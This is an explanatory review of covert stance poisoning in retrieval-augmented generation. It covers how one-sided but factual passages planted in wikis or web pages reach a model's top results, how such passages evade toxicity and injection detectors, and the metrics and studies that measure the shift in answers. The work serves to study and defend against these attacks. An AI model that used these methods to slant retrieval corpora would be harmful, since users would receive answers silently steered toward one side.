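# Covert Bias in Retrieved Passages: How One-Sided Sources Steer AI Answers and Why the Steering Is Hard to Detect

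## How retrieved passages shape an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system searches a collection of texts for a few passages that match a question and gives them to a large language model, which writes the answer from them. Developers use RAG in search engines, customer-service chatbots and tools for medicine and law. It supplies the model with recent or specialised information that its training did not include, and it lets readers trace an answer to a source.

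The answer also tends to lean the same way as the passages. That matters little when a question has one correct answer and the passages contain it. On a disputed question, a model given four passages in favour and one against will tend to answer in favour, even if all five are accurate. Anyone who can add passages to the collection therefore has some influence over the system's answers, and can use it without writing a false sentence, an insult or a command to the model. The result is covert bias, a shift in the stance or sentiment of answers with no obvious sign in the text that caused it. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) calls the deliberate version by the name in its title, and *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same thing stance poisoning.

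### From corpus to answer

The system searches a collection called its corpus, which may consist of a company's internal documents, a copy of Wikipedia or pages from the open web. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system prepares the corpus in advance. Software cuts each document into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding, and stores the embeddings in a database. The model that produces the embeddings, called the encoder, has learned to produce similar embeddings for texts with similar content. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, each embedding has 1,024 numbers.

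When a question arrives, the part of the system known as the retriever turns it into an embedding too and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ a passage and $E$ the encoder. The numerator is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors leaves the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. (Some systems skip the division and rank by the dot product alone.) The retriever then keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores. In the notation of a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, with $D$ for the corpus, the step is

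$$R(q,D)=\text{Top}_k\left(\{\text{sim}(q,d) : d\in D\}\right)$$

The number of retrieved passages, $k$, is usually small. Wu and Saxena used five because many of the Wikipedia pages in their tests are longer than 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With pages that long, a larger $k$ slows the system down, lets in irrelevant text and may exceed the model's input limit.

The system combines the chosen passages, the question and some instructions into a prompt and sends it to the language model, called the generator. The instructions often require the generator to stay close to the passages. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues instructed the model to write three to five sentences, to ground every claim in the documents, and not to refuse or call the documents insufficient. A generator that follows such instructions has little room to supply a missing side from its own training. Yang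 and colleagues point out that the more faithfully a model follows its material, the more likely the balance of that material is to carry over into the answer. A slanted answer can therefore come from a system that is working as designed.

Models also have leanings of their own, which can shape an answer. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how readily language models change position on controversial issues, found that every model tested on the full set of issues leaned towards "pro" before reading any arguments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a side, and on 19 issues more than 30% of its responses were refusals. Those refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even when the arguments for and against were balanced. A lean in one answer could therefore come from the model, the passages or both. To attribute it to the passages, an experimenter has to compare answers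 with and without them.

### Stance and sentiment

Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral on a disputed question. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text towards its subject. The two often match, but a text can also support something in harsh language or oppose it in a kind tone. For example, some of the passages that Yang and colleagues planted (added to the corpus in order to change answers) supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting with harsh terms such as "disaster" and "nonstarter". The software they had trained to recognise stance labelled two of these passages as opposed to the machines.

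Which of the two matters depends on the question. For a policy, readers would naturally ask whether the answer supports or opposes it. For a company or a politician, there may be no proposition to support or oppose, and the concern is that answers have become warmer or colder in tone.

A passage can be one-sided even if all its claims are true. For example, a paragraph might praise voting machines for their speed and their help to blind voters but leave out what they cost and how often they break down. An editor checking it for errors would find none, though they could call it incomplete.

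### More visible kinds of poisoning

Security researchers use the term "corpus poisoning" for adding texts to a corpus to change an AI's answers. They have mostly studied texts that contain something specific a checker can look for.

The best-known kind of attack aims to produce a false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that planting five texts per question in a corpus of millions could make a system give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker, such as the wrong name for the head of a company. The attack succeeded for 90% to 97% of the questions.

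In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post that made false claims about his talent for eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claims, as he recounts in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, and the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) lists the episode as an AI incident. False answers do harm, but a reader or a fact-checker can check them against the record.

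Other planted texts contain a hidden command addressed to the model, a technique known as prompt injection. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) and the CtrlRAG attack both use it. Commands do not look like ordinary prose, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught them at a very high rate with few false alarms. Abusive text, which is meant to colour answers with insults or slurs, is even more conspicuous because word lists and toxicity classifiers exist to find it.

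Wu and Saxena require the passages they plant for covert bias to have three properties: they rank high for the question, lean further to one side than the genuine passages, and contain no false statements, profanity or instructions. The usual ways of assessing attacks don't suit such passages well. Attack success rates are based on wrong answers, and a disputed question may not have one. In their survey, Tran and colleagues sort attacks by whether they damage accuracy, privacy or fairness, and they define unfairness as a disparity between demographic groups. An accurate but one-sided answer about voting machines does not fit well into any of these categories.

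The line between covert bias and more detectable attacks is not perfectly sharp. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a neutral-sounding passage gives the model no instructions but introduces an invented criterion for comparing products. A careful check could still expose the attack because the criterion is fictitious.

### Who can add passages, and what they know

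An attacker of this kind must be able to add or change text in a source that the system searches. Any editor of an open wiki can do this. Moderators revert bad edits, but a corpus built from a periodic copy of the wiki keeps any that were still there when the copy was made. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) conservatively estimated that well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents in such a copy. The study was about training data, but a retrieval system can search the same copies.

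Fluent planted text may also survive longer. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience judged whether planted passages would get through a first review. They passed 34% of the passages made by the PoisonedRAG method and 78% of a more fluent set. This evidence is thin because only three people rated the passages, and they did so outside Wikipedia. The study itself describes the result as only suggestive.

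Anyone who publishes a web page can reach any system that searches the web, as Germain's hot dog example showed. People who comment on other people's pages may reach these systems more easily, because those pages already rank well. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report from the results. Pages with user-generated content, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research.

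Employees, customers or anyone else who can get a file onto the right computer can add to a private collection. Chaudhari and colleagues think an email or a download is enough to get a file there, but Zhang and colleagues say that assuming write access is often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores. Their objection is fair, and it makes the open web and open wikis the more convincing setting for what follows.

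Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. They usually assume the attacker can insert passages but cannot read or delete existing ones. A white-box attacker can also inspect the system's models, which is plausible because some products use a public encoder; Zou and colleagues name NVIDIA's ChatRTX. A black-box attacker cannot inspect the models, but the other access allowed varies by study. Tran and colleagues let the attacker send questions to the retriever and see what it returns, while Zou and colleagues do not. An attacker without access can still use a surrogate retriever in place of the target's. Similarly, Wu and Saxena judged the lean of candidate passages with a different encoder from the one in the system under attack.

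Luo and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker on the open web knows neither the exact question nor the model that will answer it. This may not be much of an obstacle to covert bias, because a passage that argues one side of a well-known controversy is relevant to most ways of asking about it. The attacker mainly has to know which controversies people ask about.

### From a small share of the corpus to most of the context

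Suppose that a corpus holds 30 passages relevant to the question of whether elections should use voting machines, and that someone plants 7 more, all in favour. The planted share of the relevant passages is

$$\frac{7}{30+7}=\frac{7}{37}\approx 18.9\%$$

Suppose that 4 of the 7 reach the top five. They make up 80% of the passages the generator reads. The fifth passage is the only one that could present the opposing case, and it may not do so. The other 29 genuine passages are still in the corpus but have no effect on the answer.

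The cut makes this jump possible, but the planted passages also need an advantage in the ranking. If the retriever drew five of the 37 passages at random, it would pick about one planted passage on average, and four or more only about once in 400 draws. Planted passages can easily gain an advantage, because a short text that addresses the question directly tends to score above a long article that deals with it in passing.

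The size of the jump varies a great deal in practice. The example uses the same number of planted passages as Yang and colleagues, who planted seven per topic, all slanted in one direction, and computed the share in the same way. That share averaged 18.9% over 42 topics. The planted passages were a far smaller fraction of the whole corpus, at about 0.6% (294 planted documents and 51,898 clean ones). The table compares the example with the two studies' measurements.

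| Setting | Planted passages | Share of relevant passages | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 7 | 18.9% | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues, passages in favour | 7 per topic | 18.9% (mean) | 35% |
| Yang and colleagues, passages against | 7 per topic | 18.9% (mean) | 28% |
| Wu and Saxena | 1 per question | about 9% | 19–20% |
| Wu and Saxena | 5 per question | about 33% | 92–93% |
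| Wu and Saxena | 10 per question | about 50% | 97–98% |

The 80% in the example is well above what Yang and colleagues saw and below what Wu and Saxena saw with five passages. The most likely reason the two studies differ is that Wu and Saxena had a model write each passage for one particular question, whereas Yang and colleagues used the same passages for all five questions on a topic. The planted passages also competed with different material, long Wikipedia pages in one study and short arguments about the same controversy in the other. In the row with a single planted passage, a figure of 19% to 20% means that the passage took one of the five places nearly every time, since one passage can fill at most 20% of them.

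Planted passages also push relevant ones out of the top results. In Wu and Saxena's tests without an attack, 64% of the top five passages were genuine ones that human assessors had marked as relevant. With five planted passages, that share fell to 6% or 7%.

The ranking does not balance opposing views, because the similarity formula compares the question with one passage at a time. A fourth text in favour of voting machines is not marked down because three others are already on the list, nor is the only text against them moved up. Yang and colleagues say that more elaborate retrievers, which rank in two stages or combine several methods, are better at finding relevant content but still place no constraint on which sides it represents.

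A larger $k$ would dilute the planted passages. Seven of them can fill the top five, but at most 70% of a top ten and 35% of a top twenty. However, a larger $k$ would also make prompts longer, noisier and slower to process, which is why designers chose a small $k$.

Repeated searches do not guarantee variety. The agents that Luo and colleagues survey may search tens or hundreds of times for one report, and what they read early shapes what they search for next. Zhang and colleagues found that differently worded searches kept returning the same few pages. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

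## How the lean of a passage or an answer is measured

To tell whether planted passages have shifted an AI system's answers, researchers need to quantify how far those answers lean. Experiments on covert bias use four main measures. Three count or average labels assigned to each answer, such as "negative" or "in favour". The fourth is calculated directly from embeddings.

### The share of negative answers

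The simplest measure is the percentage of answers with a negative tone. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used it in *BadRAG* to study passages that the retriever picks only when a question mentions a chosen subject, such as a particular politician. The share of negative answers to such questions rose from 0.22% to 72%.

The result is easy to understand, and because the starting percentage is so close to zero, chance is unlikely to explain the rise. But the percentage only records whether each answer is critical. It misses a shift from warm to lukewarm and counts a mildly critical answer the same as a hostile one. A courteous answer that gives only the arguments against a policy could also pass as neutral, so this measure is least suited to detecting politely worded covert bias.

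### Average stance variation

Average stance variation (ASV) uses stance instead of tone. Each answer scores 0 if it opposes the proposition, 1 if it is neutral and 2 if it supports it. The experimenter compares the scores before and after the attack, ignores the direction of the change, and averages over all $n$ questions:

$$\text{ASV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|v_i^{\text{after}}-v_i^{\text{before}}\right|$$

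Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some scores change even without an attack. In tests of two small open models on controversial topics, this background variation produced an ASV of about 0.24, equivalent to 24 answers in 100 moving by one step. Experimenters subtract this from the result, so an ASV of 0.49 under attack counts as a change of 0.25.

The formula's weakness is that it ignores direction. Suppose an attacker wants answers to be more supportive of a policy, and 30 of 100 answers move one step towards support while 20 move one step away. The ASV is 0.50, although the net movement towards the attacker's goal is 0.10. An attack that only made answers more erratic would also raise the score. Subtracting the background variation does not solve this, because it removes only the variation present before the attack.

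### The stance score

The stance score of Yang and colleagues keeps the direction. A language model labels each answer as for, neutral or against, which count as +1, 0 and −1, and the score is the average:

$$s=\frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q\in Q'}v(a_q),\qquad v(a_q)\in\{+1,0,-1\}$$

Here $a_q$ is the answer to question $q$, and $Q'$ is the set of questions with a usable answer. Refusals, answers that a content filter blocked and answers for which the judge's output was unreadable are not usable. If these counted as 0, a system would appear more balanced when it began refusing more questions.

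Leaving out the missing answers could also distort the score if they would have leaned differently from the rest. The possible error is usually small. Google's Gemma-4-31B had the most missing answers, 18 out of 210 in one test, and scored +0.318 on the other 192. Its score would have been about +0.20 if all 18 had been against and about +0.38 if all had been for.

A more serious limitation is that opposite leanings cancel out. In another test, the score was +0.373 over 209 answers, which means 78 more answers were for than against. That could be 78 for, none against and 131 neutral, or it could be 143 for, 65 against and 1 neutral, which would be a far more opinionated system.

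Political slants can cancel in the same way, because "for" means support for whatever the question proposes. A system that consistently took the left-wing side would be for stricter gun laws and against stricter voter identification laws. It would score 0 over a set of questions where the left-wing side is "for" on half and "against" on the other half.

Yang and colleagues also calculate a 95% confidence interval for each score by repeatedly resampling whole topics at random, since the five questions on a topic are likely to get similar answers. They warn that an interval that includes 0 does not establish balance. One of their intervals runs from −0.067 to +0.113, so it is compatible with no lean and also with about 11 more answers for than against in every 100.

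### The polarization score

Wu and Saxena wanted a measure that needs no labels and can give degrees of lean. They start with a small set of passages that express different views on one question (eight in their attack) and turn them into embeddings. They then use principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. With the embeddings as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{E}$, the first component is the direction $\mathbf{u}$, of length 1, along which they are most spread out:

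$$\mathbf{u}=\underset{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \text{Var}(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{u})$$

The polarization score of a passage $d$ is its position along that direction, $PS(d)=\mathbf{u}\cdot E(d)$. Wu and Saxena define bias as the distance between this score and the score of a reference passage, such as one people have labelled neutral.

An example with two dimensions shows how it works. Let the axis be (0.6, 0.8), and take three passages whose embeddings are centred, meaning that the average embedding has been subtracted from each:

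| Passage | Centred embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 | +0.5 |
| B | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × (−0.4) | −0.5 |
| C | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.3) | 0 |

A and B are at opposite ends of the axis. C scores 0, but it is as far from the centre as the other two, at right angles to the axis. It might be neutral, or it might take a strong position on some other part of the debate. The signs of the scores are arbitrary, because the axis (−0.6, −0.8) fits the data equally well and would swap the scores of A and B. Someone has to look at the passages to learn which end stands for support.

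Two passages with close embeddings must have close scores. The squared distance between two embeddings is the sum of their squared differences along all the components $\mathbf{u}_k$, which are at right angles to one another. The difference in polarization score is just one of those terms, and none of the others can be negative:

$$\lVert E(d_1)-E(d_2)\rVert^2=\sum_k\big((E(d_1)-E(d_2))\cdot\mathbf{u}_k\big)^2\ \ge\ \big(PS(d_1)-PS(d_2)\big)^2$$

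For example, a passage at (0.35, 0.35) is about 0.07 away from A, and its score of 0.49 differs from A's by only 0.01. Passages with the same score can still be far apart, since (0.4, −0.3) and (−0.4, 0.3) both score 0 but are 1 unit apart. Wu and Saxena present the fact that nearby passages get similar scores as an advantage, but this also limits what the score can distinguish. If an encoder gives nearly the same embedding to "the law should pass" and "the law should not pass", their polarization scores will also be nearly the same.

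To check that the score reflects stance, Wu and Saxena had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, rate passages from 50 randomly chosen questions on a seven-point scale from opposition to support. The average rank correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.896, where 1 would mean identical order. This is strong agreement about the order of the passages, but it does not show that a shift of 0.1 in the score means the same for every question. They report that the scores also matched their own reading of the passages, but they leave a study with human raters to future work.

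They also acknowledge that real debates can have several dimensions and that their score uses only one. Another problem is that the first component captures whatever varies most, which may not be stance. It probably is stance in their attack, because they asked a model to write passages with opposing views. But BiasDef, the filter they built on the score, has to find its axis in the passages the retriever returns, which may differ mainly in subject or style. One of their test sets includes a question about how two film directors' backgrounds shaped their work. That question has no obvious "for" and "against", but the analysis still produces an axis and a score.

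### How well language models judge stance

Yang and colleagues tested their judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, on 50 answers, and it matched the reference labels on 45. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.850. However, a model drafted the reference labels, and one of the researchers then reviewed them. All 50 answers also came from systems that were not under attack.

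Studies with independent human raters give mixed results. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the stance of 200 free-text answers. The average correlation was 0.77 between pairs of people and 0.79 between pairs of models, so the models were about as consistent with each other as the people were. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared models with people directly and found a correlation of 0.626 on 100 answers, chosen from the type on which the model judges disagreed most.

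*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, shows how much a model judge's measured agreement with people depends on the cases chosen. Two people rated 50 pairs of answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.75. The figure was 0.25 lower for Anthropic's Claude and 0.42 lower for the Chinese model GLM-4.7, but half of the pairs had been chosen because they had produced the most disagreement. On the randomly chosen half, Claude reached 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the two people. The two model judges also led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons, which suggests that they are more dependable for averages than for single answers. Models still have trouble with fine distinctions. When they ranked arguments by political position in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), they agreed with people substantially less than people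 agreed with each other.

An answer's lean is hard to measure partly because some answers don't express a clear stance. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models to react to politicians' posts by answering multiple-choice questions, writing a reply, and quoting the post with a comment. Their judge model labelled 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments correctly. But when they tested one model on 1,460 posts to which it had given consistent multiple-choice answers, all three methods produced the same stance only 48.9% of the time. They checked 30 disagreements by hand, covering 90 responses, and found only three wrong labels from the judge, but 22 responses that expressed a stance weakly or with qualifications and so may not have one correct label.

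Errors that all judges share are harder to find. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), every model tested on stance softened strong political judgments towards neutral. Adding more judges would not correct this. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) argues that models are not independent experts, because they often share political tendencies, and that high agreement among them can hide a common mistake.

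How much these errors distort the results depends on the measure. A judge that always leans slightly one way should affect scores before and after an attack about equally, so most of the error cancels out. A judge that rates strong views as milder than they are will make an attack look weaker than it is. Random mistakes tend to shrink the measured change in the stance score, but they inflate the raw ASV, where a mistake in either direction counts as movement. The most misleading error would be one caused by the attack. If planted passages made answers harsher in tone and the judge mistook harshness for opposition, the results would show a change of stance that had not happened.

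### Why zero does not mean fair

A score of zero shows that a text is balanced only if the judge gives balanced texts a zero. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested this with three sample texts on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Three model judges gave the left-leaning text an average of +50.1 and the right-leaning text −62.3. The balanced text averaged +15.5, less than half as far from the left-leaning text's score as from the right-leaning text's. Because there was only one balanced text, the text itself may have leaned a little. The judges gave it very similar scores, but their agreement doesn't show that neutral texts score zero.

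Even with a perfect judge, the midpoint is not always the right answer. Yang and colleagues chose questions with no widely accepted answer, so balance is a reasonable aim. But one of Wu and Saxena's examples is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The evidence strongly supports its safety, so an answer that gave both sides equal weight would mislead. Researchers can avoid deciding where the fair point lies by comparing answers with and without the planted passages, but this cannot show whether the answer was fair before the passages were added.

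### Why results on different scales cannot be compared

The same change can look large or small depending on the measure. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, with 30 answers for, 40 neutral and 30 against. After an attack, 35 answers move one step towards "for" and 5 move one step the other way, leaving 50 for, 30 neutral and 20 against. The stance score rises by 0.30. The ASV is 0.40, or 0.16 after subtracting a background of 0.24. The share of answers against falls by 10 percentage points, while the share with a negative tone might not change. These labels are not enough to calculate the polarization score, which depends on the embeddings of the answers.

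Results can be hard to compare even within one study. Wu and Saxena report each shift as a percentage of the average size of the score before the attack, and that average differs between their test sets. With five planted passages pushing in the negative direction, answers shifted by 125% on a set of controversial questions and by 454% on a set adapted from factual questions. The starting averages were 0.060 and 0.013, so the 454% shift was smaller in absolute terms, at about 0.059 compared with 0.075.

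## Experiments with true but one-sided passages

Three studies have planted passages of this kind in a corpus and measured how far the answers moved. All three found that answers moved towards the planted side, but the effects can't be meaningfully ranked by size because each study used a different measure (the share of negative answers, the polarization score and the stance score). The studies also differ in how many passages it took to move the answers, how well the researchers established that the passages were true, and how far the models' existing leanings could explain the results.

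### Real articles about Trump, TikTok and "Chinese"

The oldest of the three is BadRAG, which Xue and colleagues released in June 2024. To turn answers against Donald Trump, their attacker collects critical articles from outlets such as CNN or Fox, filters them and adds text based on them to the corpus. Xue and colleagues chose real articles because they expected a model's safety training to block invented or abusive text but not slanted journalism.

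The experiments covered Trump, the video app TikTok and "Chinese". ChatGPT wrote 300 open-ended requests about each subject, such as one for an analysis of Trump's immigration policy. The genuine passages came from Wikipedia, and the ten planted ones made up about 0.04% of the corpus. ChatGPT also rated each answer's sentiment towards the subject from −5 to +5, and any score below 0 counted as negative. The table gives the share of negative answers before and after the attack.

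| Model | Donald Trump | TikTok | "Chinese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.22% → 72.0% | 3.01% → 79.2% | 0% → 29.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.03% → 52.5% | 3.27% → 76.1% | 0% → 17.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.46% → 67.2% | 4.31% → 83.9% | 0.16% → 36.9% |

The answers didn't become noticeably worse in other ways. ChatGPT rated their quality out of 10, and the average fell only from 7.4 to 7.2. Favourable articles also steered GPT-4, raising the share of positive answers from 65.5% to 94.8% on Trump and from 51.6% to 95.2% on "Chinese".

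Xue and colleagues also tried passages that attacked Trump openly. GPT-4's answers were then negative only 4.19% of the time, compared with 72% for the selected articles. They suggest that GPT-4 can detect text written to be offensive, whereas the articles were factual and had probably been in its training data, so its safety training did not interfere. If so, a filter for abusive language would have removed the open attacks, which had little effect, but kept the selected articles.

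The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not rule out others. The hostile passages differed from the articles in tone, in origin and probably in accuracy, and any of these could explain the gap. Falsehood alone is an unlikely reason, since the PoisonedRAG attack got models to repeat plainly false answers most of the time. Tone seems more likely. A test with rude but accurate passages and polite but false ones could have separated the effects of tone and accuracy.

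Each planted article also carried a short meaningless string, which the researchers had tuned to the retriever so that the article would rank high for questions on the subject. BadRAG therefore did not test the effect of selected facts alone. The string probably had little effect on the sentiment of the answers, because it had no meaning, and the hostile passages barely changed the answers even though they presumably carried it too. But it did change which passages the generator received. Without it, an ordinary critical article might not have ranked high enough to reach the generator, so the 72% result depends on an attacker who can inspect the retriever.

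### Passages written for a single question

Wu and Saxena, who first posted their study in December 2025 and later revised it, did not use the string. Their attacker can add passages but cannot inspect the target system or its corpus. The main tests used 452 controversial questions and a corpus of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. For each question, a mid-sized open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, wrote ten passages on each of two opposing sides. The researchers planted one, five or ten passages from one side and collected three answers, then did the same for the other side.

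An attacker in this design does not need to know anything about the subject. The polarization score identifies the two ends of the debate, and the study labels a push towards one end positive and towards the other negative. These labels are arbitrary, so "positive" may mean support on one question and opposition on the next. The averages therefore show that answers can move in either direction along an axis, but not that anyone moved a whole set of answers towards one political party. That would require someone to read the passages and choose the side for each question.

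A single planted passage took one of the top five places nearly every time, and five or ten planted passages took almost all of them. Relevant genuine passages made up 54% of the top five with one planted passage, but only 1% with ten. With five or ten planted passages, the experiment therefore mostly tests what a model does when almost everything it reads takes one side.

How well this worked depended on the question. On the controversial questions, 86% to 87.5% of the written passages were both more similar to the question than every genuine passage and slanted the intended way, as the study required. This fell to between 72% and 76% on open-ended questions adapted from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and to between 44% and 50% on conversations from Reddit. Wu and Saxena attribute the decline to narrower questions, which leave less room for opposing views. They expect the attack to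 have less scope on subjects with a strong factual consensus, because it is hard to write a passage that departs far from the consensus and is still accurate.

To test whether the choice of generator mattered, the researchers gave identical passages to three models: Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the DeepSeek model that had also written the planted passages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All three models' answers moved in the planted direction by similar amounts, so the larger commercial model was no safer than the small open ones. The answers moved further as the number of planted passages grew. Across the 452 questions, larger shifts in the passages also tended to produce larger shifts in the answers.

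One of the paper's illustrations suggests what such a shift might look like to a reader. The question is whether governments should impose stricter limits on carbon emissions. The original answer states that the scientific consensus supports stricter limits and that they would probably create jobs in the long run. The slanted answer, in an equally measured tone, grants that they would help the environment but emphasizes economic damage and job losses in manufacturing.

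The size of the shifts is harder to interpret. The percentages Wu and Saxena report are large because the scores started near zero. For all three models, the average score before the attack was only about 0.06 to 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a shift of about 0.075 can count as 125%.

A better yardstick for the shift is the difference between two roughly balanced sets of text, which Wu and Saxena report elsewhere in the paper. They compared the average score of their model-written passages, before selecting a side, with the average for the genuine passages that the retriever returned. The two differed by 0.02 or less on average, and the attack moved answers nearly four times as far. This comparison doesn't show whether a reader would notice the shift, because the score measures distances between embeddings and has no natural unit of opinion.

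The answers moved even though the instructions told the generator to think critically, weigh the arguments and evidence, and reach its own conclusion without simply summarising the passages. This is good evidence that such an instruction does not prevent the problem, but weaker evidence that it is useless, because these tests have no matching set of answers without it. The wording may even have contributed to the lean, since a model told to reach a conclusion has to take a position, and the obvious one is the side that nearly all its material supports.

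### Passages checked by people

Yang and colleagues (October 2026) used smaller doses, of two, four, five or seven planted passages per topic, and took more care to establish that the passages were true. They took 42 topics from a public list of controversial issues and asked five questions on each, 210 in total. The planted passages all supported the proposition in one version of the corpus and all opposed it in the other. A language model wrote them by reworking human-written arguments on the same topics. They were 45 to 82 words long, with the same median length as the human-written arguments already in the corpus.

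Two people independently checked 252 of the 588 planted passages, three for each topic and side. They assessed whether the source material supported every verifiable claim, whether the passage was clearly one-sided, and whether it took the intended side. All 252 passed all three checks. If the sample is representative, probably no more than about 1% of the passages contain errors.

The 100% figure was reached after reviewers re-examined passages that had raised factual concerns and settled any disagreements. The paper reports only the final verdicts. The test was also whether the sources supported a claim, which is a lower bar than whether the claim is true. One planted passage on voting machines reads, "Expert consensus condemns the alternative and vindicates paper-backed machines." That claim may well have a source, but a sceptical editor would still ask which experts it refers to.

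Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers in the main experiment. Its stance scores moved further from zero with every increase in the dose:

| Planted per topic | Share of relevant passages | Score, passages in favour | Score, passages against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

None of the eight 95% confidence intervals includes zero, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence of a lean even at the lowest dose. A better comparison is +0.043, the same model's score with no planted passages. At the lowest dose in favour, the interval runs from +0.014 to +0.215 and includes that score, so the evidence for an effect there is weak. At the lowest dose against, the interval runs from −0.234 to −0.019 and excludes both zero and +0.043.

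Without an attack, the score was +0.043. The highest dose raised it by 0.330 or lowered it by 0.368, equivalent to roughly a third of the answers moving one step. The comparison is approximate because the answers without an attack came from an earlier run, for which the researchers hadn't recorded the exact model version.

The opposing passages had the larger effect although fewer of them reached the generator. On average, 1.4 of the generator's five passages were planted in the "against" test, compared with 1.7 in the "in favour" test. This could be because objections sway the model more, because the judge model labels answers as opposed more readily, or because the two sets of passages differ in style. Yang and colleagues list similar possibilities as questions for future work.

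They then repeated the highest dose with four other generators, using the same passages and judge. The last column below is the gap between each model's two scores.

| Generator | Passages in favour | Passages against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 |
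| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 |

Four of the five models moved a long way in both directions. The exception is Google's Gemma, which reached only −0.095 (interval −0.188 to zero) with opposing passages. Missing answers don't explain this, because Gemma gave no usable answer to only 9 of the 210 questions in that test, and its score would have been only about −0.13 even if all 9 had been against.

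Gemma seems to have followed the passages less closely than the other models did, since the gap between its two scores is little more than half the size of theirs. It may also lean towards "for" to begin with, but a constant lean would not explain the smaller gap, because it would raise both scores by the same amount. Yang and colleagues did not measure any of the four additional models without planted passages, so the lean and the weaker response cannot be separated with confidence.

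They also ran a cleaner test of whether instructions help, using the same passages but adding a warning that the documents might be unbalanced and telling the model to weigh the best evidence on each side. At the highest dose, the warning reduced the lean in Claude's score by about a third with passages in favour (from +0.373 to +0.256) and by about a tenth with passages against (from −0.325 to −0.291). Yang and colleagues point out that an instruction cannot supply arguments that the retriever has left out.

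The experiment was narrow, using one retriever and only English questions from a single source. Forbidding the model to call the documents insufficient also probably made the effect larger than it would be in a system that lets the model say its sources are one-sided.

### How the three studies compare

#### Dose

"Ten passages" means something different in each study. In BadRAG, ten passages had to cover 300 differently worded requests about a subject, which the tuned string made possible. Wu and Saxena's passages each had to match only one question, a considerable advantage that a real attacker would only sometimes have. Yang and colleagues' passages had no tuned string and served five questions on a topic, so their setup is probably the closest to what someone could do by publishing a few ordinary web pages on a controversy.

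The studies also differ in how much of the generator's material was planted. In Wu and Saxena's tests, the planted share jumps from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it averaged 28% to 35% at the highest dose. Xue and colleagues recorded how often at least one planted passage was retrieved, so the share is unknown.

The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that planted passages can shift a model's answers without making up most of its input. This matters for detection because a set of five passages with one or two slanted ones looks unremarkable. But the figure of 1.7 planted passages out of five is an average over 210 questions. Some questions may have drawn four or five planted passages and others none, in which case much of the shift could come from questions where planted passages were the majority.

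#### Truthfulness

The evidence that the passages were true gets stronger from one study to the next. Xue and colleagues relied on the fact that their articles came from established outlets, but they reworked the articles before planting them. Wu and Saxena say they told their model to be factually correct, though the instructions printed in their appendix cover viewpoint, tone and persuasiveness. Still, an automated fact-checker rated the checkable sentences in their planted passages as at least as well supported as those in the genuine ones. Only Yang and colleagues had people compare the passages with sources.

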